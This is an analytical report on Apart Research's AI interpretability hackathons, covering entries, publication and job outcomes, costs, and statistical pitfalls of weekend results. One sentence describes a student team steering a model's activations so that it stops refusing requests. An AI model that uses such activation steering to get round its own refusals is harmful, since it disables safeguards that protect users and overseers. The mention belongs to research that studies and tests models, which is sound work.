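Two of the new methods in November were numerical measures, which *Results from the interpretability hackathon* (2022) summarises. One team measured sparsity, which usually means how many values are zero or close to it, and found that in GPT-2 it rises towards the middle layers and falls towards the end. Another team devised a score for how hard an image classifier is to interpret and tried it on two older networks, AlexNet and VGG19. A team can compute such a number for many layers in an afternoon. Showing that the number measures the right thing is much harder, because there is no agreed ranking of networks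 by interpretability to compare it with.

In January, one team placed attention heads in a space where similar heads are close together. Another team extended contrast-consistent search, a published method for searching a model's activations, without labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

Studies that each examined a single behaviour covered a wider range of models. One team studied why the speech recognition model Whisper repeats itself when audio ends in silence. Others looked at how GPT-2 XL handles words like "and", "or" and "not", and how altered images change an Atari-playing agent's actions. In January, roksanagow's *In search of linguistic concepts* examined whether the language model BERT represents concepts such as sarcasm, formality and humour.

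The fourth prize in January went to a team of nine studying soft prompts. A soft prompt is a list of vectors that a researcher trains and puts in front of the text instead of words. The team trained several on GPT-2 for the same task, such as simple addition, and got a different result each time. They then mixed pairs of them,

*p* = λ*p*₁ + (1 − λ)*p*₂, with λ between 0 and 1,

and found that the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. They concluded that the working prompts form a convex set, meaning that anything on the straight line between two members is also a member. A handful of successful mixtures cannot establish this for the whole set. Nanda was unsure how convincing the results were, according to *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits & interpretability web apps*, but was impressed by how much the team had got done on a technically hard project.

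### Small models and known answers

Mitelut, Scheurer and Petersson chose a logical operation on bits for *Algorithmic bit-wise boolean task on a transformer*, and another November team studied a transformer playing a one-armed bandit.

The Connect Four team, one of the four winners in November, also chose a task with a known answer. Mathematicians have solved the game, so there are known rules for playing it perfectly, and the team wanted to know whether a trained network represents them. They used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A researcher picks a concept, say "the opponent has three in a row", and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's activations on boards with and without it. The classifier gives a direction *v* in the space of activations. If *r* is the list of activations on some board and *h*(*r*) is the network's score for a move, then

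*S* = ∇*h*(*r*) · *v*

measures how much the score rises when the activations shift slightly towards the concept. The TCAV score is the proportion of boards on which *S* is positive.

The team reported finding both simple and complex concepts, and said this helped them beat the network. Nanda liked the idea but thought they hadn't made much progress, perhaps because TCAV is messy to apply.

In *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kran, Davies and colleagues (2023) had an even better reference for checking their findings. They used a tool called Tracr to compile a short sequence-reversal program into the weights of a transformer, and compared this with a transformer that had learned the task from examples. They reported that the attention heads in the learned model's first three layers seemed redundant. The judge pointed out that they had only looked at attention patterns and had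 not tested the claim by ablating attention in those layers. The judge also thought the learned model was much bigger than it needed to be, which made it harder to interpret.

### Testing other people's results

Only four entries, all from November, mainly tested or repeated published work, but two of them won prizes. One was the ROME project. The other was the entry on backup heads by Sato, Mukobi and Govil, who found that the backups take over no matter how the researcher ablates the original heads. They also found "backup backup heads", which take over when the backups are ablated too. Nanda called this hilarious and fascinating, and wanted to know why the heads react this way.

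Chris Mathwin looked in Battlestar for the circuit that handles the sentence about Mary and John. Battlestar is a version of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers trained from a different random start. The fourth team looked in one of Nanda's eight-layer models for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

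A team that tests a published claim learns something whether or not the claim holds up. Unfortunately, no team clearly did this in January, although the pronoun team tried someone else's new tool.

### Web apps and one conceptual piece

Two web apps were submitted in January. *Trafo Mech Int on the web!*, by Heimersheim and Ng, let people make standard interpretability plots without writing code, and the pair finished it almost 19 hours before the deadline. *Interactive Layerscope*, by Levoso, González and Lonsberry, extended one of Nanda's tools to show a whole layer of neurons at once. When Nanda came to judge it, the live version had timed out and the team had forgotten to link the notebook. Nanda wanted to see a public version and a clear case where looking at the whole layer had revealed something.

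In November, one team visualised how the wording of a prompt affects the range of a GPT-3 model's answers and its social biases. *Interpretability at a glance*, by Åslund, Hanspal and Kori, probably belongs in this group too, judging by its title.

No entry was clearly pure theory. The closest was *Iterative summarization interpretability*, in which Poupart used repeated summarisation to explore the Telephone Theorem. This is the idea that when information passes through a long chain of steps, each part of it either survives almost perfectly or disappears. The entry was still an experiment, and the judge asked for more detail on how Poupart had trained the networks and for more quantitative results. The scoring may have discouraged essays, since an argument without an experiment would have scored badly on reproducibility.

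### What happened to the 40 entries

Five of the 40 can be traced to a later publication of some kind.

| Entry | What followed |
|---|---|
| Foote's text-shortening program | N2G workshop paper and a longer paper, 2023 |
| Side effects of ROME | Paper in the Findings of the ACL, July 2023 |
| The "an" neuron | Blog post, February 2023; Neo's 2024 paper on similar neurons |
| Pronoun circuit | Example in the ACDC paper, 2023 |
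| Web app for plots | Heimersheim's tutorial on LessWrong, January 2023 |

The teams themselves turned only two of the 40 entries (5%) directly into papers. The total rises to four (10%) with the ACDC paper, mostly by other researchers, and Neo's follow-up, and to five (12.5%) with the tutorial.

If we treat the 40 entries as a random sample of what such hackathons produce, the 95% confidence interval for the share published is about 1% to 17% counting only papers by the teams, and 4% to 27% counting publications of any kind. The true intervals are a little wider because the entries are not independent. Mathwin entered both hackathons, and five members of the soft prompt team had also worked on Connect Four.

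Missed publications are a bigger problem. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page lists only 13 posts from the hackathons, and about half are announcements, talks or summaries of results. A team that published on its own site, or wrote a paper under a new title a year later, would be easy to miss, so five is a minimum. If one in seven of the other 35 entries also led to a publication of any kind, the share would double to 25%.

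The five traced entries were four of the eight prizewinners and one of the 32 other entries. The judges may have picked the most promising work, and winners also got more attention and encouragement afterwards. But winners are easier to trace because Apart writes about them, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### What the teams intended

According to the Alignment Jam page, five teams said on the January entry form that someone on the team wanted to work towards publishing the project, eight said maybe and two said no.

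The answers did not predict well what happened. Miller and Neo said maybe, as did Mathwin and Corlouer. Heimersheim and Ng said no, but Heimersheim's tutorial appeared the day after the deadline. None of the five teams that said yes is among the traced entries. With so few teams, this could easily be chance, and some of the five may have published work that is hard to find. Teams also filled in the form too early, before they had any feedback from the judges. Nanda told Miller and Neo only afterwards that their project would make a solid blog post.

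Few entries went further, probably because people went back to their jobs and degrees on Monday and nobody expected anything more from them. Lack of interest on Sunday night doesn't explain it, since 13 of the 15 teams were at least open to continuing.

### The Studio and the Fellowship

Apart's follow-up programme is meant to fix this. In 2023 it consisted only of the Fellowship, then called the Apart Lab. Fellows ran their own projects and became first authors, while Apart provided mentors, project management, deadlines and internal review.

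In late 2024 Apart Research added the Studio, a four-to-six-week step between the hackathon and the Fellowship in which a team turns its hackathon idea into a research proposal. The Fellowship, which now lasts four to six months, is for turning that proposal into a conference paper. In its November 2025 funding appeal, Apart said that many recent Studio proposals had gone straight into NeurIPS workshops.

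Most participants never reach these stages. Apart's appeal calls letting people go after the hackathon or the Studio "a feature", because it leaves more support for the strongest projects. By then, about 45 people had been through the Studio in roughly a year.

### Apart's totals

In 2023, Apart held 17 hackathons with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects. The table gives running totals for all subjects, not just interpretability.

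| Date | Events | Participants | Reports | Fellows | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2023 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | 3, with 5 more under review |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | not given | 105 | 22 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 |
| About January 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | not given | not given | 22 |

The first row comes from a funding application in which Apart Research counted events from November 2022. The second comes from one of its later applications, and the last from its Meetup page.

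The latest overall totals are from January 2026 and are now well out of date. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams at a biosecurity hackathon in April 2026. The Bogotá and Mexican sites produced another 30 entries in June. By late 2026 the number of reports must be well above 485, but the number of papers is unknown.

The totals also suggest that Apart's definitions or record-keeping changed. There was one report for every six participants until the end of 2023, and one for every 14 between then and November 2025. More people may have been dropping out, or Apart may have started counting some who only signed up. Part of the reason could also be that the total includes the participants, but not the reports, from a hackathon of over 1,000 people that was under way when Apart published the appeal.

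The number of events is also uncertain. The count rose by ten in about two months around the end of 2025, although Apart had reported only five hackathons in the previous five months.

### Why 4.5% is not a conversion rate

There were 22 papers for 485 reports, or about 4.5%. Teams turned a similar share of the first 40 entries into papers (5%), but the match may well be a coincidence because several things distort the 4.5% figure.

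Two problems make the ratio too high. First, some papers did not start as hackathon entries. One participant in a March 2024 hackathon joined a project in Apart's lab shortly afterwards and presented it at ICLR 2025. The hackathon brought in an author, but the paper didn't necessarily grow out of a weekend report. Second, one entry can lead to several papers. Foote's led to N2G, and Apart later published DeepDecipher, a tool that displays N2G's results.

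Other problems make the figure too low. The Studio and the Fellowship together take about five to seven and a half months, and conference review takes several more. A team that entered a hackathon in the summer of 2025 had almost no chance of a conference paper by November. The earlier totals show the effect of this delay. Around the end of 2023, Apart had three accepted papers from 209 reports, or 1.4%. Dividing the 22 later papers by those same 209 reports gives 10.5%. This is too high, since some of the papers must have come from later events, but it shows how much the choice of date matters.

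The count of papers also seems to be out of date. Apart gave the same total of 22 in mid-2025, November 2025 and about January 2026. But the November appeal also mentions six acceptances since June: one paper at the main NeurIPS conference, four at its workshops and another hackathon project. Adding these would raise the ratio to 5.8%. The figure of 485 reports also appears with different numbers of events, so Apart probably did not update all its totals together. The paper count may also omit papers that former participants wrote without Apart.

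The totals cover every subject from interpretability to governance, so they are weak evidence about interpretability in particular. A policy memo may also be useful without becoming a peer-reviewed paper.

Figures for single events avoid some of these problems. Two of the 25 entries at the November 2022 hackathon led to papers (8%). A later hackathon on failures in systems of several AI agents had 21 entries and led to two NeurIPS workshop papers, or up to 10%. However, Apart used both events as success stories, so they may not be typical, and no January 2023 team turned its entry directly into a paper. A reasonable guess is that between 2% and 10% of entries at a typical event lead to papers.

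### Other hackathons and longer programmes

This would not be a bad result for a hackathon. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (2020), Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb found that most software projects from the hackathon website Devpost stopped soon after the event. Winning teams were more likely to continue in the short term, much as the prize-winners did at Apart's first two events. But a software project counts as continuing if someone keeps changing the code, which is far easier than getting a paper through peer review.

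Scientific hack weeks are closer in subject, since researchers spend about five days analyzing data in fields such as astronomy and neuroscience. *Hack weeks as a model for data science education and collaboration* (Huppenkothen et al., 2018) describes several of them, based mainly on surveys of participants. These surveys measure learning and collaboration better than they measure how many projects end in a paper.

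EleutherAI's summer programme is a better guide to what extra time can do. Participants in its 12 projects often kept working for several months after it ended. At least four papers appeared at conference workshops, and a few more were under submission. For most of the participants involved, it was their first publication. Other projects produced a Python package or a website. If the four papers came from different projects, at least a third of the projects led to a workshop paper.

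Apart's Fellowship may do even better. If its teams have three to five members, the 105 fellows formed 21 to 35 teams. Their 22 papers would then amount to roughly one for every one or two teams, although some teams may have written more than one and others had not finished. Most of the drop-off therefore happens between the weekend and the Fellowship, which only about 2% of participants had entered by November 2025.

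## What participants gained: skill, motivation and jobs

Most participants go no further than the hackathon, so any benefit to them must come from the weekend itself. Apart and the local organisers have asked many participants whether they enjoyed it and what they plan to do next. They know much less about whether participants became better researchers. They have also counted the jobs participants got, but cannot tell how many resulted from the hackathons.

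### Motivation straight after the event

Apart surveyed participants after the November 2022 interpretability hackathon. The 28 who replied put their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5%. At the much smaller language model hackathon six weeks earlier, participants' stated probability of working in alignment rose by an average of 12.5%, but Apart did not specify whether this meant percentage points. The November increase was 7.5 points, or 14% of the starting figure, so which event had the larger increase depends on how the 12.5% was calculated.

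Apart Research's 2023 funding application *Six-month support for a Program Manager* reports a similar figure from several surveys, a 9.15% increase in the self-reported probability of a career in AI safety.

Only 28 of the roughly 70 people who submitted something replied, and their average rise of 7.5 points in likelihood of working on interpretability is likely to be too high for the whole group, because people who had a good weekend are probably more willing to fill in the organisers' form. If the other 42 did not change their minds, the average rise across the group falls to 3 points. If they became 5 points less likely to work on interpretability, there is no average rise.

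The average also doesn't show how many people changed. It would be the same if seven people each went up by 30 points and the other 21 stayed where they were, or if all 28 went up by 7 or 8. The second case would probably matter much less for who ends up in the field.

According to LessWrong, Apart posted the results on 17 November, so everyone had answered within four days of the end of the hackathon. Apart does not seem to have asked them again later, and there was no comparison group. Someone who spends a weekend on interpretability and already puts their chance of working on it above 50% may be moving towards the field anyway.

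The replies from Bogotá in June 2026 were even more positive. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) reports that 16 of the 33 people who came answered Apart's survey. Fifteen said they were significantly more interested in AI safety than before, and 14 said they were actively trying to move into the field. Those 14 would be 42% of everyone who came, even if none of the 17 people who didn't reply were trying to do so.

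Gelves advises interpreting this cautiously, with good reason. The site had favoured applicants who were already engaged with AI safety, so some of the 14 were probably trying to move into the field before they arrived. Nine of the 16 said they were continuing their project or had started related work, which is more useful because somebody could check it in a year.

Renan Araujo, who ran a site for Brazilian students in April 2023, described one participant's progress in a comment on Apart Research's application. The participant had dropped out of AI governance, but led a team, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a research fellowship. One clear change of behaviour among about 30 participants is a more modest result than the surveys suggest, although Araujo may not have heard about everyone.

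Georgia Tech's AI safety group tried to reach people with no particular interest in the subject by adding a safety track to the university's general AI hackathon in autumn 2024. In *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*, Yixiong estimates that of about 350 participants, 100 engaged with AI safety a little and 20 more seriously. Those 20 were only 6% of participants, but they had not come for AI safety, so a change in one of them is arguably worth more than a slightly higher score from someone who was already keen.

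### Which skills a weekend exercises

Hackathon participants take a project from a question to a written report, which many of them have never done. Most of the 25 people who submitted a report in Bogotá had never done AI safety research. At Georgia Tech, 16 teams with about 50 members entered the safety track. Yixiong thought six of the projects were solid, mostly by people new to AI safety, and called the rest "very noisy". Much of the noise came from letting teams submit the same project to as many tracks as they liked.

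One of the six came close to interpretability. The team changed a model's activations to steer it away from refusing requests, then measured how often it still refused. Newcomers to this kind of work had generally programmed before, and Yixiong noticed that people wanted to use the tools they already knew. A good entry therefore partly reflects skills the team had before the event.

Participants get practice in narrowing a question, running experiments with an unfamiliar library and explaining a result to strangers. They get less teaching than one might expect. Georgia Tech's participants complained that talks and workshops took time away from their projects. Erin Robertson, who hosted three of Apart's hackathons in London, liked being able to offer technical events without "loads of effort to mentor and guide the attendees". Without much mentoring, beginners have to notice their own mistakes.

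Much of the expert help comes from the judges, after the work is over. According to *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026), in September 2026 Apart asked judges at a hackathon on AI incidents to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including writing feedback. That is enough time to point out a missing control or a badly labelled figure. The team then has to decide on its own whether to fix the problem.

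A weekend gives participants little practice in checking other explanations. The "an" neuron and ROME project teams seem to have done most of this checking in the weeks and months afterwards. A team that stops on Sunday evening usually has one result and one explanation, has had little time to test either, and cannot easily repeat the experiment on a second model or with new prompts.

Participants learn to abandon bad ideas early in the weekend, and teams often discard several by Sunday morning. It is much harder to drop a project at noon on Sunday because a promising plot now looks like a fluke. The deadline is at two, there are prizes, and the team would have nothing else to submit, whereas a researcher with another week could start again.

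### Where Nanda puts short projects

Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* was about "how to speedrun your way to maybe doing something useful" in a weekend. By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers not to worry about usefulness in their first projects. Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, recommends this order:

| Stage | Length | Aim |
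|---|---|---|
| Basics | A month at most | Understand the main techniques and code them on a small model |
| Throwaway projects | 1–5 days each, for 2–4 weeks | Practise exploring a problem and testing hunches |
| Longer projects | Blocks of 1–2 weeks | Choose better questions, test results more strictly and write them up |

A hackathon is about as long as one of the throwaway projects that Nanda recommends starting with. He recommends them because people learn fastest where they get feedback fastest. Researchers can see within minutes that an experiment has failed, but it can take months to find out whether a question was worth asking. Beginners should therefore borrow a question, for instance by slightly extending a published paper, and leave writing up for later unless they find something they want to share.

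Hackathons follow only part of this advice. Apart offers lists of questions, but it also requires a report, and judges reward novelty, so participants spend some of their roughly 17 hours on skills that Nanda would postpone. Without having to write up their work, though, people may not notice the gaps in their argument. Nanda himself says that researchers often discover while writing which experiments they forgot.

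The bigger difference is repetition, since one hackathon gives a person only one attempt. In Nanda's plan, a beginner does several small projects in a row and spends at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong. In the longer projects, they switch to something else after each one- or two-week block unless the work looks very promising. Someone who attended a hackathon every month and reviewed each project properly would come closer to the plan, but they would need most of a year to get the practice that Nanda fits into a few weeks.

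Nanda also warns that being convinced of a hypothesis is very different from it being true, and that novices often read too much into weak evidence to find a positive result. He would rather see a well-analysed negative result than a poorly supported positive one. A mentor can help with this. When he began supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made, but a hackathon ends before the first check-in would take place.

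Nanda still thinks a weekend is a good way to find out whether one likes the work. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning its basics, he replied that they would probably learn much more about which area suits them by trying a small project over a weekend than by reading papers. If he is right, a participant who discovers that they dislike interpretability has gained something valuable, even though their answer would have lowered the average in Apart's survey.

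Apart and the local organisers do not seem to have tested anyone's research skill before and after a hackathon. Better entries over the years would not show that hackathons improve skill either, because a good part of the improvement must come from the much stronger AI systems that teams now use to write their code. Nanda found the researchers he supervised strikingly better than those of six months earlier, and he attributed a good part of this to better language models.

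### Thirty placements

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 30 job placements at more than 20 organisations. That is about 0.6% of its more than 5,000 participants, or about 0.75% excluding the 1,000 or more people whose hackathon was still under way.

The 30 placements equal 29% of the number of fellows (105), but the share of fellows who found jobs may be lower, because some of the 30 people placed may never have been fellows. If half of them were not, the share would be 14%.

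Apart may have missed some placements. In 2023, Kran wrote that Apart lacked the capacity to track everyone's career, and in 2025 it was still working on better data from local sites, whose organisers had reported further career changes. Most participants were not looking for a job in any case. Many were students, and Kran estimated that 30–40% were mid-career technical professionals, some of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs.

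"Placement" is also a broad term. The employers Kran listed in a 2025 reply to the forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), but also an organisation concerned with AI and animals. Interpretability was fairly well represented, since Martian, one of Apart's hackathon partners, hired four people to lead research in its new interpretability team.

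Apart Research's *About* page lists newer totals of more than 8,700 participants, 1,700 projects and 60 publications, though some of the publications may not be peer-reviewed. It does not list placements, so the 0.6% figure cannot be updated.

### Four careers

Clement Neo's career is the clearest example of one that followed an interpretability hackathon. He was presumably the third-year undergraduate in the pair that won in January 2023. By mid-2025, he had been a research intern at Oxford and was a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute, while supporting Apart's researchers part-time. NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025) describes him explaining the subject to students there. In June 2026, the listing for Apart Research's *HackTalk* described him as the founder of Neo Research, who works on evaluating AI models.

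The hackathon gave Neo a result, an audience and contact with people who later worked with him. He may well have found these another way, since he was evidently good at this kind of work from the start.

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier of the ROME team later became Apart's research director. According to Apart Research, he had a doctorate in quantum optics and had worked as an AI engineer at several start-ups. Most of that experience probably came before November 2022. The weekend was useful because it moved an already capable scientist into AI safety, but it can hardly have taught him how to do science.

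Sami Jawhar had founded several companies and had a background in physics and robotics when he entered a hackathon that Apart ran with METR in March 2024. METR hired him, largely because of his project there. Apart has told funders that the event helped METR identify people to hire and gave it hundreds of tasks for testing AI models.

Philip Quirke's story is closer to retraining. Apart Research describes him as an IT professional who came with no AI experience, wrote five papers and became a research lead at Martian. But FAR.AI, a safety research organisation where he also worked, notes in its profile *Philip Quirke* that he had been a software architect and had managed teams of up to 30. He also spent much longer than a weekend with Apart.

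Apart has a reason to collect stories like these. During its 2025 fundraising campaign, Kran wrote that the team had been surprised by how important anecdotes were and had included too few in its grant applications. The stories are good evidence that such careers happen, but they can't show how often, because participants who simply return to their old jobs are unlikely to write testimonials.

### Selection or training

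All four of these people might have succeeded because a hackathon made them better, or because it attracted people who were already good. Comparing participants with other people does not separate the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of participants later work in AI safety, that 7% of them would have done so without the hackathon, and that 2% of similar engineers who never came do so. Then

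observed gap = (10% − 7%) + (7% − 2%) = 3% + 5% = 8%.

The hackathon caused only 3 of the 8 percentage points, and the other 5 were there before it began. Real data can provide the 10% and perhaps the 2%, but never the 7%.

Bogotá's results show how hard it is to rule out luck. The site submitted 11 of the hackathon's 216 entries, and six of them ranked in the top fifth, where we would expect about two. A single site of this size would do this well by luck only about 1% of the time. But there were 17 sites, which made it more likely that at least one would do so, and the organiser of the most successful site is the most likely to write about it.

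If the rankings were more than luck, good applicants or good mentoring could explain them. Gelves could choose from 179 applicants and asked each what they would work on and how they would begin. The site also had expert mentors available throughout the weekend, which Gelves believes no other site offered. Gelves thinks answers to that question predict the quality of entries better than credentials do, but nobody saw what the rejected applicants would have submitted.

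Allocating places by lottery would help show what participants gain from a hackathon. Organisers could reject the clearly unsuitable applicants, choose at random from the rest, and a month later give everyone in the draw the same short research task, marked by graders who don't know who got a place. If the people who got a place did better, the hackathon taught them something. If they did no better but more of them had found jobs a year later, it helped through contacts, confidence or a project to show employers.

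A single site is too small to measure reliably how much participants gained. Even if Bogotá had drawn its 60 or so offers at random from all 179 applicants, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or more between those with and without an offer. Because only 33 people came, they would have had to improve by about 0.8 standard deviations to produce that difference, enough to move an average applicant ahead of nearly four in five of the others. A weekend is unlikely to do that, so several sites would need to pool their results.

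Jobs are even harder to study because so few participants get them. A trial would need about 3,900 people in each group to detect a doubling from 0.6% to 1.2%. Admission to a longer research programme is more common and would be a better outcome to measure.

Random assignment at a hackathon is feasible. The organisers of *Man vs. Machine* planned to assign participants at random to work with or without AI, and METR was to analyse the results. Randomly assigning people to a waiting list would annoy them more, but Apart holds hackathons often enough that many would wait only a month or two.

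Even without a lottery, Apart Research could compare people who took part in a hackathon with people who signed up but did not take part. The sign-up form for its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) asks for a LinkedIn profile and, optionally, for the person's current job, experience of AI safety and project idea. Apart could look up everyone who signed up a year later and compare those with similar experience. This would probably overstate the hackathon's benefits, because the people who did not take part may have been less motivated, but it would still be much better evidence than a list of successes.

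Selection is valuable in itself if it finds people whom employers would have missed. Apart is fairly open about this aim, and someone like Jawhar needed a reason for METR to look at him more than he needed training. But the scores have to be reliable enough to select on. Schipper judged eight reports in September 2026, seven of them in one long evening, and used a script to check whether the standard had stayed the same, which showed that it had slipped by three-quarters of a level.

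### What it costs

In November 2025, Apart Research told donors that a hackathon for more than 300 people would cost about $12,500, which is at most $42 per person. It put the cost of a Studio place at $1,000 and a Fellowship place at $5,000. In an earlier appeal, it had estimated as little as $30 per participant and about $3,000 in direct costs per fellow.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended two grants for four hackathons. Good Ventures' *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* records a later grant for monthly events.

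| Source | Amount | Hackathons | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022 | $130,050 | 4 | $32,500 |
| Apart's application, 2023 | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Good Ventures, January 2025 | $161,280 | 12, if it covers a year | $13,400 |
| Apart's application, mid-2025 | $50,000 | 3 | $16,700 |
| Apart's appeal, November 2025 | $12,500 | 1 | $12,500 |

Apart says that the November 2025 prices are averages and that adding one more person costs less, because the staff and infrastructure are already there. This is plausible for an online event, but it means that a donor who pays only the extra cost relies on someone else to fund the organisation.

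Apart's prices seem to total less than it spends. Up to mid-2025 it averaged about 17 hackathons and 42 fellows a year, and the Studio was taking people at a rate of about 80 a year. At the later prices, all this would cost roughly $500,000. Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months and was asking for $954,800 for the next, including $691,200 for eight full-time staff. By November it had only about four, so its costs had probably fallen, and some of the $954,800 was for research that a price per participant would not include. Kran has said that most staff time goes to the lab rather than the hackathons.

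Other people also make contributions that never appear in Apart's accounts. Partners donate computing worth $400 to each hackathon team, over $1,000 to each Studio participant and over $5,000 to each fellow. Sponsors put up more than $20,000 in prizes for the November 2025 hackathon. Judges give their time, and reading each of the 234 entries from September 2026 once would take 78 to 117 hours at 20 to 30 minutes per entry.

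The local site in Bogotá cost about $3,430 to run, or $104 per attendee, and Apart covered most of it. This excludes the central costs of judging and prizes, as well as the organisers' unpaid time. Gelves worked on the event on nights and weekends around a full-time job, and concluded that organisers' time had limited the site more than money or talent had.

At Apart's prices, 45 hackathons, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships would have cost about $1.13 million, or $38,000 for each of the 30 placements. That money also paid for research and for hackathons attended by thousands of people who didn't want a new job. But if 20 of the 30 would have found such work anyway, the cost per additional placement is $113,000.

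## How far unreviewed weekend results can be trusted

Most hackathon reports have had no review beyond a few participants' scores and a judge's comments, and readers have good reasons to distrust them. Teams choose questions that look answerable in a weekend, try several things and write up the one that worked, usually with one model and few prompts. The report stays online, but a team that has moved on has little reason to look at it again, although Mathwin did later correct the graphs of the pronoun circuit.

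### Fifty useless neurons

Trying many things causes trouble even when each test is sound. Suppose a team wants to find neurons that respond to legal language and tests 5,000 of them, roughly one layer of GPT-2 Large. In fact, none of them has anything to do with legal language. The team counts a neuron as a hit if chance alone would produce such a strong result only 1% of the time. On average,

5,000 × 0.01 = 50

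neurons pass. A report that presents the best three with some striking examples will look convincing, and readers cannot see the problem unless the team mentions the other 4,997.

Now suppose the layer also contains ten neurons that really respond to legal language, and the test detects each of them 80% of the time. The team runs the test once, then uses new text to retest the neurons that passed.

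| Neurons | Number | Expected to pass once | Expected to pass twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Useless | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |

After the first test, only 8 of the 58 hits are real (14%). After the second, an average of 6.4 out of 6.9 are real (93%). The second test takes little work because only 58 neurons are left, but it has to use new text, since the same 50 useless neurons would pass again on the old text. The team could instead set a much stricter threshold from the start. A threshold of 0.0002% (1% divided by 5,000) would keep the chance of even one false hit at about 1%, but many of the real neurons might fail it.

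A large causal effect is much harder to get by luck. Suppose patching an irrelevant neuron changes the recovered logit difference by a normally distributed random amount, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The largest change among 5,000 such neurons would typically be about 3.7 points. The actual distribution probably has more extreme values than a normal one, but the "an" neuron recovered 50% of the logit difference.

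Patching also involves very little randomness, because the same two prompts give the same result every time, so the uncertainty is about other prompts. A team that picks the neuron with the largest effect on one pair of prompts should expect a smaller effect on the next, because picking this way favors neurons whose effect is unusually large on the first pair.

### A result from GPT-2 may stay in GPT-2

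Testing only one model is a separate problem. Many teams at the first two interpretability hackathons used GPT-2, and Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that GPT-2 differs from most of the newer models they studied in a way that matters for interpretability research.

Patrawala and colleagues compared what each layer adds to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is negative when two vectors point in opposing directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens, so each layer was partly undoing what the previous one had added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models.

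A team studying GPT-2 can be right about what a layer contributes and still mislead someone working on Llama 3, where the next layer may remove part of that contribution. This removal is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so findings about late neurons, such as the one for "an", may be less affected. Peer review would not necessarily have helped, since many published papers also rely on GPT-2.

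### Remarks at a lab meeting

None of this does much harm if readers treat the reports as leads. Professional researchers publish unfinished work too. Anthropic's interpretability team asked readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat the short notes "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, and repeated the request in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

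In its 2024 notes, the team lists features from an eight-layer model but warns that they are far from a random sample, because the researchers had been looking for features relevant to safety. The team also describes trying to understand small networks that classify handwritten digits. This proved harder than expected, and the team eventually moved on to language models.

One of the notes also needed correcting. In January 2024, Anthropic recommended a training method called ghost grads, which revives units of a sparse autoencoder that have stopped activating. The method roughly doubled the computing needed, but the team reported that it worked significantly better than their previous method. The note now opens with a notice that the team's views have changed and a reference to an update from March. Anyone who adopted the method before the update may have wasted some computing.

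Hackathon reports don't have the same protection, because a hackathon team may have met on Friday and split up on Monday, whereas Anthropic's team still exists two months later and has a reputation to protect. Judges' comments help somewhat. The study of a one-layer model that jakub151 uploaded nine minutes before the deadline still has the judge's criticisms below its scores. But people who download the report or follow a direct link to it won't see those criticisms.

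Entry titles also don't consistently show that the work is informal. Apart Research lists one November 2022 entry with "An Informal Investigation" in its title. Another is called "Backup Transformer Heads are Robust to Ablation Distribution", which a reader who saw only the title would take for an established result.

A report can harm or help the field only if someone relies on it. To defend weekend reports as leads, we need cases in which a finding was right and other people used it. The pronoun circuit comes closest, since other researchers used it as an example in a published paper. Two other prizewinning entries are useful tests because they make general claims that later research could confirm or contradict.

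### Backup heads

In their confidently titled entry, Sato, Mukobi and Govil found that GPT-2's backup heads take over no matter how researchers ablate the original heads, and that the backup heads have their own backups.

Researchers now usually call this behaviour self-repair, and it is not limited to GPT-2. Eight months after the hackathon, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in a seven-billion-parameter model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). When they ablated one attention layer, a later one partly compensated. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This rules out the simplest explanation, that models develop backups only because they have had to cope with missing parts.

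Nanda's main question about the entry had been why the heads react as they do, and whether a particular direction in the activations matters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave a partial answer for GPT-2 Small. Nanda supervised the project. They found two different mechanisms:

- Two "negative" heads normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already predicted. Once the copying heads are gone, there is less to suppress, so the name's logit partly recovers. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair on this task.
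- The backup heads attend less to a name when the copying heads have already copied it. Without those heads, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate for Nanda's direction, the one that represents the name in the model's output. When they removed it from the copying heads' output, most backup heads hardly changed. Something else in that output must be controlling those heads, but the team did not identify it.

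Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested the phenomenon much more broadly. They ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of the models. Their measure was

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

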